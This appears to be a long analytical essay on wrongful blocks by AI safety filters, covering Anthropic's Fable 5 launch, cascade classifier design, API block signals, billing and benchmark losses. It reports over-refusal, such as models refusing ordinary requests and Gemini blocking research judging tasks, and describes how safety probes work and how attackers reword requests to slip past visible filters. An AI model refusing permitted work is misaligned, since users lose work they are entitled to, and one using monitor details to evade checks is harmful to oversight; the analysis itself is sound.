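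But Anthropic had alternatives besides a delay. It could have launched with a somewhat narrower filter and accepted more risk, or moved more staff to the biology filter before launch. The teacher did lose something compared with either of these. The defence also weakens once a model is on sale, because narrowing its filter no longer delays anyone's access. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page it updated in the autumn, still describes the safeguards as "intentionally broad".

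Critics of the launch were angriest about the hidden limits on AI research, which Anthropic estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Some of their arguments apply to filters more generally. Goldman quotes Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist and complained that the limits would hamper people using AI against cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Neyshabur is arguing that *B* in the threshold rule can be far larger than one researcher's wasted afternoon. If a block delays a treatment, it also harms patients who have never heard of the filter.

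Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier AI research while holding back others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy supported the view that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Wrongly blocking this kind of request might even benefit the provider by slowing a competitor. *B* would then be negative for the provider, which would gain by blocking even requests with no chance of being harmful. Neither critic shows that this was Anthropic's motive, and the restriction covered a small share of traffic. Still, a provider's judgement is least reliable when a wrongful block helps its business.

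Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised the release but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

### Moving the threshold and improving the filter

A provider can block fewer harmless requests by raising the score at which its filter blocks a request, but the filter will then miss more harmful ones. This helps users who would have been blocked but hurts the victims of misuse. Improving the filter so that it separates the scores of harmful and harmless requests more clearly can reduce both kinds of error and leave both groups better off.

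To tell which of these happened when blocks fall, one has to look at the miss rate as well, or hold one kind of error fixed and compare the other. Cunningham and colleagues published enough data to attempt this for four versions of their weapons filter. They paid testers to attack each version and counted serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

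| Version | Computing cost of the filter, relative to the oldest | Requests refused in live traffic | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per million attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage version of the same | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final version | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 5.1 |

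Reading the question and answer together roughly halved both the refusals and the vulnerability rate. Moving a threshold lowers one error by raising the other, so the filter itself seems to have improved. The last step is harder to interpret because refusals rose while vulnerabilities fell, which a stricter threshold would also produce. The vulnerability counts (13, 2, 5 and 1) are so small that chance could explain much of the difference between them. The savings in computing cost are much more certain.

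A provider can catch more harmful requests by paying for a better filter or by widening the safety margin, which leaves users with more harmless requests blocked. The first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and an increase that large gives a provider a real incentive to widen the margin instead.

### How the two-stage filter works

A two-stage filter, also called a cascade, saves money by running a cheap check on everything and a careful check on very little. Anthropic's final version works as follows:

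1. As the model writes, it produces long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. A simple formula called a probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for each token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. The system keeps a running average of the scores, so one odd word is unlikely to set it off.
3. If the average stays below a first threshold, the answer continues as normal.
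4. If the average crosses that threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained for this job.
5. The system combines the two results, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. It blocks the exchange only if the combined score crosses a final threshold.

Out of 10,000 requests, the probe sends about 550 to the classifier, and the system blocks about five. So the probe can wrongly flag a harmless request without the user noticing. If the probe blocked every request it flagged, it would block about 110 times as many. Anthropic compares the classifier's review to passing a doubtful request to a manager.

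The probe takes little extra computation because it uses numbers the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The first stage of the earlier two-stage version was a small language model that used about 77% of the filter's computing and sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. Replacing that model with a probe that needs almost no computing leaves about 23% of the original total, and sending on 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% cuts that remainder almost in half. Together, these changes reduce the filter's computing to about an eighth of what it was, which matches the measured saving. Anthropic puts the total at about 1% extra computing for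 Claude Opus 4 traffic.

The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone. To limit wrongful blocks, the training method heavily penalises the probe when it gives a harmless exchange a high harm score, because a single flag can cut off the rest of an answer.

Anthropic has used the same general design on Claude Opus 5. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe that checks every request and passes on anything it flags, and reports that cybersecurity fallbacks are less frequent on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. This may reflect a lower *L* as much as a better filter, because Opus 5 is less capable and Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of its training.

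### Rewriting the rules for biology

A cascade reduces the computation needed for careful checking, but the provider still has to teach the filter what to block. Anthropic starts with a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution. The rules for its first weapons filters, for instance, allowed help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. Anthropic used these rules to generate artificial examples of allowed and forbidden exchanges, then trained the filter on them. If the rules are vague about a harmless topic, the filter may learn to block it.

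For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in much more detail and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training data, retrained the filter, and checked that the filter still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research. Fable 5 became more useful for interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms, studying biology and some clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model.

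That other model had been Opus 4.8 at launch and was now Opus 5. The update reduced the number of biology blocks, and the better fallback should have made each remaining block less disruptive.

Anthropic says the new filter is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and retraining on more detailed rules could plausibly have that effect. But its diagram also shows the boundary moving so that the filter allows more, and the company published the 85% fall in fallbacks without miss rates from before and after. The fall could come from more accurate classification, a higher threshold for blocking, or both. Since the launch filter blocked almost everything in biology, the new one could allow many more harmless questions without letting in many harmful ones.

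### Who gets to set the threshold

Deployers can adjust many filters themselves, though usually not the ones for weapons or cyberattacks.

| Service | Loosest setting open to every deployer | What the deployer cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | Block only high-severity violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm | Turning these filters off requires Microsoft's approval |
| Gemini API | Off for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content | Protections against severe harms, such as child exploitation |
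| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | None, for each of six content categories | Filters that the model's own provider runs |
| Claude Fable 5 | No adjustable threshold | Filters for cybersecurity, biology, distillation and some AI development |

Providers' default filter settings differ widely. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, Azure blocks medium- and high-severity content unless the deployer changes the setting. Only "managed customers" can apply for full control, and Microsoft was not accepting new managed customers. According to *Safety settings*, Google leaves the adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models and relies on the model's own training for most uses. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for app developers, lists protections against cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among those that always stay on.

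This division makes sense under the threshold rule. If a video game's characters use violent language, the game's maker loses customers when the filter is too strict and gets complaints when it is too loose. The maker bears much of the harm from either mistake and knows what players expect, so it is in a good position to choose how strict the filter should be. But a deployer bears very little of the harm from a biological weapon. If deployers could turn off the filter for biological weapons, some would do so to avoid losing customers, and the public would bear the risk.

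Adjustable settings can also be confusing. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* uses "high" for the strictest filter, which blocks content even when the system has low confidence that it is harmful. On Azure, a "high" threshold is the loosest, since it blocks only the most severe content. The overview for Microsoft's newer Foundry platform labels "high" as "most restrictive", even though it describes that setting as flagging only the most severe content. A deployer who followed the label to reduce wrongful blocks would choose "low" and get more of them.

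The settings may also measure the wrong thing. The Gemini API blocks content according to how likely it is to be unsafe, not how bad the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might score as more likely to be unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", even though the second is arguably more severe. The threshold rule depends on both likelihood and severity, since a small chance of a terrible outcome can justify a block when a large chance of a mild insult may not. Deployers can partly correct for this by choosing a different level for each category. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes an enterprise version that uses both likelihood and severity by default.

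Loosening the adjustable filters doesn't always stop the blocks. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026) complained to Microsoft that requests about booking medical appointments and running a job portal still failed with the violence and self-harm filters at their loosest settings. Another filter may have blocked them, or the main model may have refused, as the wording of the error suggests. This is only one complaint, but it shows why a deployer needs to know which part of the system stopped a request before changing any settings.

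Fable 5 users can turn off automatic switching to a weaker model, but a flagged request then pauses the conversation. Large customers have gained more control over their data than over the filter. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes an arrangement Anthropic designed with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. They can keep the monitoring logs on their own systems, but Anthropic still runs the detection.

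The GDELT Project proposes judging each customer by its usual pattern of use instead of judging every answer in isolation. A newsroom that regularly covers violence could continue with 10% of its output breaking the normal rules, and a sudden rise would prompt a human review. Under the threshold rule, the customer's history would change the estimate of *p*, so the provider could block fewer harmless requests without accepting a higher risk per request. But a criminal could build up a good record first or take over a trusted account. New customers would also face stricter filters until they had a history, so a newsroom in its first month might have more stories blocked than an established rival that sends the same text.

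## What does the customer see when a request is blocked?

When a filter blocks a request, the customer may see part of an answer, a blank space, an apology, an error message, an answer from a weaker model, or an answer that looks normal but is worse than it should be. The provider decides which of these appears in its own apps. In a deployer's product, the provider sends a signal to the deployer's software, and what the customer sees depends on how that software handles it.

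### The signals that software receives

Deployers' software sends requests to a model and receives answers through an API. Every reply has a status code, such as 200 if the request succeeded or 400 if the server rejected it. Another field gives the reason the answer ended, normally that the model had finished. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* and the equivalent documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon describe quite different signals for a block.

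| Service | Block before any answer | Block during or after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Code 200, stop reason `refusal`, no text | Code 200, stop reason `refusal`, sometimes with partial text |
| OpenAI API | An error such as `invalid_prompt` or `cyber_policy` | A response marked incomplete, with the reason `content_filter` |
| Azure OpenAI | Code 400, error code `content_filter` | Code 200, finish reason `content_filter`, sometimes with partial text |
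| Gemini API | A block reason in the feedback on the prompt | Finish reason `SAFETY`, without the blocked text |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | A prepared message, stop reason `guardrail_intervened` | The same |

A deployer that uses several services has to write separate code for each to detect blocked requests. Even one service can need two checks. On Bedrock, for example, AWS passes on Claude's `refusal` signal when a filter stops a Claude model, but uses a separate signal for Amazon's own Guardrails.

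Code 200 is technically correct for a blocked request, since the server worked as intended. But the usual monitoring tools look for errors, so a deployer's dashboard can show none while the filter is blocking customers' requests. Anthropic tells developers to count refusals separately, and to count how many of the refused requests another model then answered.

### An answer cut off partway

Most chat products stream their answers, showing the words as the model writes them, so the customer has already read the opening by the time the filter flags a later sentence. Without streaming, the provider can check the whole answer before anyone sees it.

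Providers can trade speed against this risk. OpenAI sometimes delays the stream for a user it suspects of breaking its rules, runs extra checks, and shows nothing if the checks fail. Azure offers an asynchronous mode that shows text immediately and checks it afterwards, so the signal to stop can arrive about 1,000 characters (well over 100 words) after the offending passage.

Blocking a response partway through does the most damage when the deployer's software ignores the signal that it was blocked. For example, a hardware shop might run a chatbot on a Claude model, and a customer might ask it how to clean mouse droppings out of a shed.

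1. The model starts to stream its answer: "Open the doors and windows for 30 minutes. Then put on rubber gloves."
2. It begins to explain that droppings can carry hantavirus, which causes a dangerous lung disease. The filter mistakes this for dangerous biology and stops the stream.
3. The API sends the stop reason `refusal` and the category `bio`, with code 200.
4. The shop's software checks only the code. It leaves the two sentences on the screen and records the question as answered.

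The customer reads two sensible sentences and gets a broom to sweep up the droppings. The missing instruction was to soak the droppings in disinfectant and not to sweep them, because sweeping can put the virus into the air. The visible text ends with a full stop and nothing on the screen suggests that the answer is incomplete, so the customer has no reason to ask again.

A follow-up question may not help either, because the software normally resends the whole conversation with each new message, including the exchange that set off the filter. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the refusals will continue until the developer removes or rewords that exchange, or clears the conversation.

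The shop could avoid all this with a few lines of code that check the stop reason, delete the partial text, and either try another model or tell the customer the answer is incomplete. It could also turn off streaming, though customers would wait longer for every answer.

The stop reason returned to the customer is sometimes misleading. Eley (2024), in *Why does the chat completion API response stop early*, described answers on Azure that were cut short under the asynchronous filter but carried the finish reason `stop`, which normally means the model finished. The same answers arrived complete under the default filter mode. Eley saw the problem only when the model was drawing on the customer's own data, so it may have been a narrow bug. Similarly, in Anthropic's service for running agents, a blocked turn can have the stop reason `end_turn`, and the developer has to check a second field, which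 can itself be empty.

### An empty answer

If the filter acts before the model writes anything, or the provider withholds the whole answer, the software may receive a reply with no text. *Should Content property ever come back null with FinishReason=ChatFilter*, a developer discussion, describes a case where the text was missing, the finish reason pointed to a filter, and the code library raised no error. The customer might then see a blank message, a loading symbol that never stops, or a vague error message.

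Most people would press "send" again, but the same request to the same model usually gets the same result. The deployer can help by sending the request to a different model, or by explaining what happened so that the customer knows to reword the question.

Empty answers are especially easy to miss in bulk work. Suppose a clinic submits 10,000 letters to be summarised overnight. Anthropic's batch service labels a blocked letter "succeeded" because it processed the request. At a block rate of 0.05%, about five patients would have no usable summary in the morning, and the clinic would find out only if its software checked for the `refusal` stop reason or somebody opened those files.

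### A generic refusal

Some systems replace the answer with a stock apology. With Bedrock Guardrails, the deployer writes this message in advance and can make it as helpful or as vague as they like. The message is returned as ordinary text, so a program that doesn't check the stop reason will store it as an answer.

A stock apology can leave even the deployer unsure why a request was blocked. Xinyu He (2026), a Microsoft employee, reported that a model on Azure had begun to reply "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request" when a user typed "hi", although nobody had changed the code or the instructions. The reply from Microsoft's support forum explained how to find the request's correlation ID, which support staff can use to trace the request. Customers have no access to that ID, so they can only try again or complain to the deployer.

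On Claude, the form of the reply may show whether the model or a filter blocked the request, but Anthropic's documents conflict on this. The streaming guide lists the model's own refusals as standard text responses, which would mean that only a filter's block carries the `refusal` stop reason. The billing guide applies that stop reason to both. A developer who needs to know whether to reword the instructions or report a faulty filter is better off testing this than relying on either document.

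### An error with a reason

An error is harder for software to overlook, and it often includes an explanation, though usually one that gives little detail. For a blocked prompt, Microsoft's documentation gives the sample message "The response was filtered", although the model never produced a response. *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, a developer's complaint from August 2025, reproduces an OpenAI error message that says the prompt may violate the usage policy and suggests trying a different prompt. The message doesn't identify the rule or the words that caused the problem.

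Claude's signal is more specific. It includes the category and can include a sentence of explanation that the deployer can show to the customer, but neither identifies the passage that triggered the filter. Someone whose 40-page report triggers the biology filter learns that the problem is related to biology but still has to search the report for it.

Users of OpenAI's own products get a notice that an extra check is running, and the product may then withhold the content. OpenAI suggests narrowing the request to the necessary context, such as by asking how to fix a security flaw without including details of how to exploit it. It also says that rewording doesn't change whether a request is allowed. Narrowing the request is useful when the filter has misclassified a clumsy question, but much less so when the user's work requires the exploit details.

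Automatic retries can make the effects of a wrongful block worse. Many programs resend a request after an error, which is sensible if the network failed. But OpenAI warns organisations whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, and if such requests continue, it cuts off their access to the model, usually after seven days. A program that resends every wrongly flagged request five times could make it look as if a deployer is repeatedly breaking the rules when it has done nothing wrong.

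A customer may also see an error because of someone else's requests. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that the whole organisation can temporarily lose access after suspicious activity if the deployer hasn't given each user a separate identifier. One customer's security questions could then shut out everyone else who uses the product. With identifiers, OpenAI can limit the suspension to one user, although it says on a related page that it cannot currently lift a complete block on an individual identifier.

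### Blocks caused by text the user did not type

Anthropic checks everything the model reads, so a paragraph in an attached PDF can get a harmless question blocked. The flagged text may stay in the conversation, where it can trigger the filter again on every later turn.

The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* gives an extreme case. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Claude Code switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 at the start of nearly every session, including one in which the only thing typed was "hello!". The word itself is an unlikely cause. Some background text that the tool supplied seems more likely, though the article doesn't identify any. (Its headline is also wrong: the 5% was Anthropic's figure for blocks in all sessions, whatever the user typed.)

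The cause of a block is even harder to find when an agent is doing research. In *Responses API with Deep Research with MCP Tool*, a developer describes research tasks that a content filter left incomplete, although nothing in the files the agent was reading seemed likely to trigger it. Other inputs worked. The developer asked for a way to see the intermediate results, since the trigger could have been in something the agent found or wrote.

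The deployer's own instructions can also cause a block. One of Claude's filters blocks attempts to make the model reveal its internal reasoning, and a deployer can trigger it by asking the model to fill in a "reasoning" field before each answer. That request might be in a tool description that customers never see. Anthropic recommends no fallback for this category, so the customer gets no answer until the deployer rewrites the instructions.

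Users can start a new conversation, remove the file or turn off memory, then ask again. Deployers can remove one source at a time until the block disappears. But these methods only work if they suspect that the background text caused the block, and the natural reaction to a blocked question is to reword it.

### A labelled fallback

With a labelled fallback, the customer gets an answer and learns that a different model wrote it. Anthropic's apps rerun the blocked request on an Opus model, show a notice about the switch, and label the answer with that model's name. Biology requests currently go to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. The second model has its own filters, which can also block the request.

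The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. A user who asks one question that the filter blocks, then spends an hour on unrelated work in the same conversation, will do all of that work with the weaker model unless they notice the setting. Switching back may trigger another block because the original question is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing that message first.

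Deployers who use the API have to enable fallback themselves. They can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose one. The reply includes a marker where one model took over from another, and the deployer decides whether to tell the customer.

A deployer that wants to tell its customers can still get it wrong:

- If the block comes partway through a streamed answer, the weaker model continues from the text already on the screen. The start of the stream names the original model, so software that reads only the start will credit it with the whole answer.
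- After a fallback, Anthropic sends later messages in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Those replies have no handover marker, because no model declined them. Software that looks only for the marker will label the first answer correctly and leave the rest unlabelled.
- If the second model is overloaded, no fallback takes place and the customer gets the original block.
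- An agent may hand parts of its work to other agents, and each of these needs its own fallback setting. One without it can fail while the main agent carries on.

When a request is blocked, a fallback answer from a weaker model, labelled as such, is better for most customers than an apology or an empty answer, as long as they see the label. If they don't, they may blame the better model for the weaker one's mistakes.

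### An answer made worse without notice

A provider can also switch models without saying so. In February 2026, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, asked in the forum thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* why the logs showed an older model than the one selected. A user who had completed OpenAI's cybersecurity verification also reported the problem and said the drop in quality was easy to notice. These are only forum reports, but the log entry is fairly strong evidence of the switch because the server's reply contained the name GPT-5.2.

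Fable 5's hidden safeguard for frontier AI development would not have left even that trace. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduced the relevant passage from the 319-page system card, the safety report that Anthropic published at launch on 9 June. When the system detected requests about subjects such as training infrastructure or the design of AI chips, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would limit how useful the answer was. The card listed three methods:

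- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are patterns added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adjusts a small number of the model's learned values.

The end user would see a normal answer from Fable 5, and the deployer's software would receive the normal signals. Neither the user nor the deployer would know that anything had happened, so neither could appeal, reword the request or switch models.

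Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so the safeguard could affect a large share of some customers' requests. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they used Claude as much as the average customer, the safeguard would weaken the responses to about 30% of their requests. If they used it ten times as much, the share would be about 3%.

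Anthropic wanted Fable 5's safeguard to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally powerful systems without equally strong safeguards. It hid the safeguard because people who see each block can keep rewording a request until the notice disappears. To stop this, a visible filter has to cover a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. In a post of 11 June, copied in full in frb's *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic explained that it could ship a hidden safeguard sooner and "with very few false positives".

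That argument is reasonable, but hiding the safeguard also makes its mistakes harder to find, because customers can't report a wrongful block they don't know about. Anthropic could still check samples of the affected traffic, but outsiders could not test whether the false positives really were few.

The main objection was that customers could no longer trust the answers. Ready (2026) wrote *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* as the developer of a small travel app that uses its own trained ranking model. If Claude gave bad advice about that ranking model, Ready could not tell whether Claude was confused, the problem was unsolvable, or a hidden restriction had taken effect. Ready misquotes the estimate as 0.03% of developers rather than 0.03% of traffic, but the objection doesn't depend on the number, because even a developer who never triggered the safeguard would have the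 same doubt about every disappointing answer.

Goldman reported that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, told followers it was "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Several people who replied to Anthropic's post pointed out that silent changes make it impossible to compare models fairly, because a tester can't tell which results the safeguard affected.

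A hidden safeguard can harm legitimate customers more than a visible one, even if it makes fewer mistakes. If a developer loses five minutes to a visible fallback but an hour to following bad advice from a secretly weakened answer, hiding the safeguard would help legitimate developers only if it made fewer than a twelfth as many mistakes. Anthropic published neither safeguard's error rate, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures.

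Anthropic gave way and apologised in a post, calling its decision to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change in a revision dated 11 June.

The change didn't satisfy everyone. One user replied that anyone who wanted an answer from Opus would have asked Opus, and complained about having to stop the answer, select Fable again and retry. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction.

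The increase in wrongful blocks that Anthropic had warned of may not have lasted. By September 2026, Anthropic listed frontier AI development among the categories with low volumes of false positives, and used this to justify charging for blocks in that category. The rate of false positives could still be high, since few people ask about training infrastructure. But the visible filter seems to have stayed in service without producing many wrongful blocks, and customers can now see and report the ones they encounter.

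### Differences between web apps and APIs

A customer may also get a more restricted answer depending on whether they use the web or API version of a model. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They wrote 100 sensitive statements, 20 each on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other topics such as crime. During one week in October 2025, they put each statement to both versions of both models, which produced 400 answers. They then compared the web and API answers to see which was more "moderated", a term that covered warnings and evasive replies as well as refusals.

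| Judge | Gemini: web more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: web more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the researchers, judging together | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

All three rows show the web version as more restrictive, but they don't fully support the paper's conclusion that web versions are consistently so. The human judges found the web version stricter in nine pairs and the API stricter in five, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about two times in five. Only Claude Haiku's judgements showed a large difference, and its judgements about moderation agreed with the humans' only slightly more often than expected by chance.

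A separate classifier that rated each answer individually marked 86% of ChatGPT's web answers as moderated, compared with 26% of its API answers. Gemini's rate was lower on the web (78%) than through the API (89%).

Even if the difference between web and API answers is real, a filter may not be the cause. ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long on the web as through the API, while Gemini's were shorter on the web. This suggests that the providers use different instructions or settings in their apps than in their APIs, which could also change how cautious the answers sound.

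The study doesn't measure wrongful blocks either. Some statements were legitimate questions, such as what happened in Tiananmen Square, but others were hateful or asked how to kill a political leader. Lipphardt and colleagues included no harmless statements for comparison. They did run into almost certainly wrongful blocking when they tried to use Gemini as another judge. Its API blocked every request to assess how the answers were moderated, on stated safety grounds.

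## Who pays in money, time and lost work?

A wrongly blocked request usually adds less than a dollar to the bill, even when it includes a long document. The larger burdens are worse answers, lost time for users and extra work for deployers, none of which appear on a provider's invoice.

### What Anthropic charges for a block

Anthropic charges by the token, at one rate for input (the text a model reads) and a higher rate for output (the text it writes). Since 24 September 2026, the charge for a blocked request has depended on which filter stopped it and when.

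| Subject of the filter | Block before any output | Block partway through an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, frontier AI development, or extracting the model's reasoning | Customer pays for the input | Customer pays for the input and the output so far |
| Cybersecurity, other harms, or no named category | Free | Customer pays for the input and the output so far |

If another model then answers, Anthropic charges for that answer separately, at that model's rates. The rules cover Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on every cloud platform. Even a free block counts toward the customer's rate limit, which caps how much the customer can send in a given period.

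Anthropic has changed its rules on charging for blocked requests twice in four months. On 2 June, a week before it launched Fable 5, it stopped charging for requests blocked before any output, and in September it resumed charging for three categories of them, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Bricken and colleagues' launch-day guide describes the June rules, so a developer who still relies on it will expect biology blocks to be free. Anthropic warns that the list of charged categories may change again.

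Anthropic says it charges for these blocks to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its filters. Someone looking for a jailbreak may need thousands of attempts, and without the charge every blocked one would be free. But the charge is a weak deterrent. At Fable 5.2's prices, 10,000 blocked prompts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $80. The same number of 50,000-token prompts would cost $4,000, which might stop a hobbyist but not the well-resourced groups that Anthropic worries about most.

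Anthropic charges for blocks only in categories where it finds few false positives, which spares most programmers and security staff. This limit helps biologists less, because Anthropic counts a block on dual-use biology as correct. A virologist with a legitimate request therefore pays for the block, and the figures that justify the charge don't count it as a false positive. Anthropic also describes those figures inconsistently: its help page refers to low false-positive rates, while its developer documentation refers to low volumes of false positives. A low volume could simply mean that few people ask about the subject.

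### An invoice at current prices

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, which take over blocked requests, each cost $5 for input and $25 for output, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*.

Suppose a deployer's customer uploads a 50,000-token report, about the length of a short book, and asks a question that takes 2,000 tokens to answer. The table assumes that token counts are the same for every model and that no part of the request is stored from an earlier one.

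| What happens | Fable 5.2 | Opus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 answers | $0.48 | – | $0.48 |
| Biology filter blocks before any output, with no fallback | $0.40 | – | $0.40 |
| Biology filter blocks before any output, and Opus 5 answers | $0.40 | $0.30 | $0.70 |
| Cybersecurity filter blocks before any output, and Opus 4.8 answers | Free | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Cybersecurity filter blocks after 1,000 tokens of a streamed answer, and Opus 4.8 finishes it | $0.44 | $0.28 | $0.72 |

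A blocked biology question costs 46% more than an answer from Fable 5.2 and more than twice as much as asking Opus 5 directly, even though the customer gets only Opus 5's answer. When the cybersecurity filter blocks a question at the start, the deployer pays only for the weaker model's answer, which seems fair, but the deployer pays the most when that filter acts halfway through.

The fallback models are also poor value. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* allows only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as fallbacks for Fable 5.2. This excludes Opus 5.5, which is newer than both and costs only $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

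Switching to a fallback model adds another cost in long conversations. Providers can keep a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, which is much cheaper to read than processing the whole text again with each message. Each model has its own cache, so the fallback model has to build one from scratch. For a 100,000-token conversation, reading Fable 5.2's cache costs 2 cents, while writing a new one for Opus 5 costs about 63 cents.

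Anthropic gives a credit that lowers this charge to 5 cents, the price of reading an existing Opus 5 cache. The company applies it automatically if the deployer uses its built-in fallback. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, deployers who write their own retry code get the credit only if, within five minutes, they send back a token that came with the block and keep the rest of the request essentially unchanged. Anthropic gives no credit for requests it processes in batches or for blocks on Haiku 5.5, the successor to the small model Haiku 4.5.

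For most deployers, these charges add up to very little. Suppose an app sends 100,000 requests a month like the one in the table, for a normal bill of $48,000. If the biology filter blocks 0.26% of them and Opus 5 answers instead, the bill rises by about $57. A biology-teaching app with the same traffic could pay much more. If the filter blocked 30% of its requests, the bill would rise by $6,600, or 14%, and those answers would come from Opus 5, the weaker model. The deployer would save $12,000 a month by sending those questions straight to Opus 5, if it could recognise them in advance.

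Amazon sells its filter as a separate product and charges only for the types of check that the deployer turns on. It announced a large price cut for these checks in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (AWS, 2024). A deployer that uses them with a Claude model can still pay for both the check and the input to Claude when a request fails, because Amazon's filter may pass a biology question that Anthropic's filter then blocks.

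### How much worse the answers get

The best-known figure for the loss of quality is Fable 5's fall from 93.18% to 55.56% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, but neither score shows how Fable 5 performs without filters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that the testing company Vals AI ran the benchmark with fallback on and published two sets of scores. The 93.18% includes Opus 4.8's answers to the blocked questions, and the 55.56% counts every blocked question as wrong.

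The gap of almost 38 percentage points comes from questions that the filter blocked and Opus 4.8 then got right. A deployer could lose that much by not setting up fallback. With fallback, the loss on this test was probably much smaller, since the combined score was still the second highest. How much someone asking graduate-level science questions lost therefore depended far more on whether the deployer had set up fallback than on the difference between the two models.

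Agents' Last Exam, which tests long tasks with checkable results, gives a better idea of how much worse the weaker model does. On the tasks Fable 5 finished without being diverted, it passed 22.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. So replacing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on tasks like these would mean about 30% fewer passes.

People more often cite the 17.6% pass rate on the tasks that Fable 5's filters diverted to Opus 4.8. Comparing that with 22.8% is less informative because the two rates come from different tasks, some of which may have been easier or harder for any model. Fable 5 also did part of the work on some of the diverted tasks before the switch. The published figures are hard to reconcile, too, because the testers reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, but its combined pass rate of 22.0%, if it is a simple average, implies that only about 15% were diverted.

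These tests overstate the loss in ordinary use, mainly because they contain far more science than most people's work. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused almost all biology and cybersecurity questions, yet counting every refusal as a failure lowered its overall index score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index. Fable 5 still ranked first on that index, and it set a record of 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test, despite refusing 9% of the questions.

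Counting a block as a failure also assumes that the user gives up, when many would reword the question or ask another model. The tests used the filters from June, which Anthropic has since loosened, and biology questions now go to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

More recent results suggest that the loss has become small even in some scientific work. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same capabilities, but Mythos is for vetted organisations and has looser filters. On a test of AI agents doing scientific research, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The 0.7-point gap could easily be chance. This result doesn't show that virologists lose as little, because a general science test may contain few of the requests that the filter blocks.

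Benchmarks can understate the loss because most test questions stand alone, so a block on one doesn't affect the next. In a long piece of work, the weaker model may take over early and make a mistake that affects everything after it.

### Extra work for deployers

A deployer has to write code to handle blocks before the first one happens. Anthropic's API has no account-wide setting for fallback, so the deployer must request it in every call to the model. Bricken and colleagues warn that developers often forget to do this in less obvious places, such as a button that regenerates an answer. An app can therefore handle a block properly on the first request but fail when the customer presses that button.

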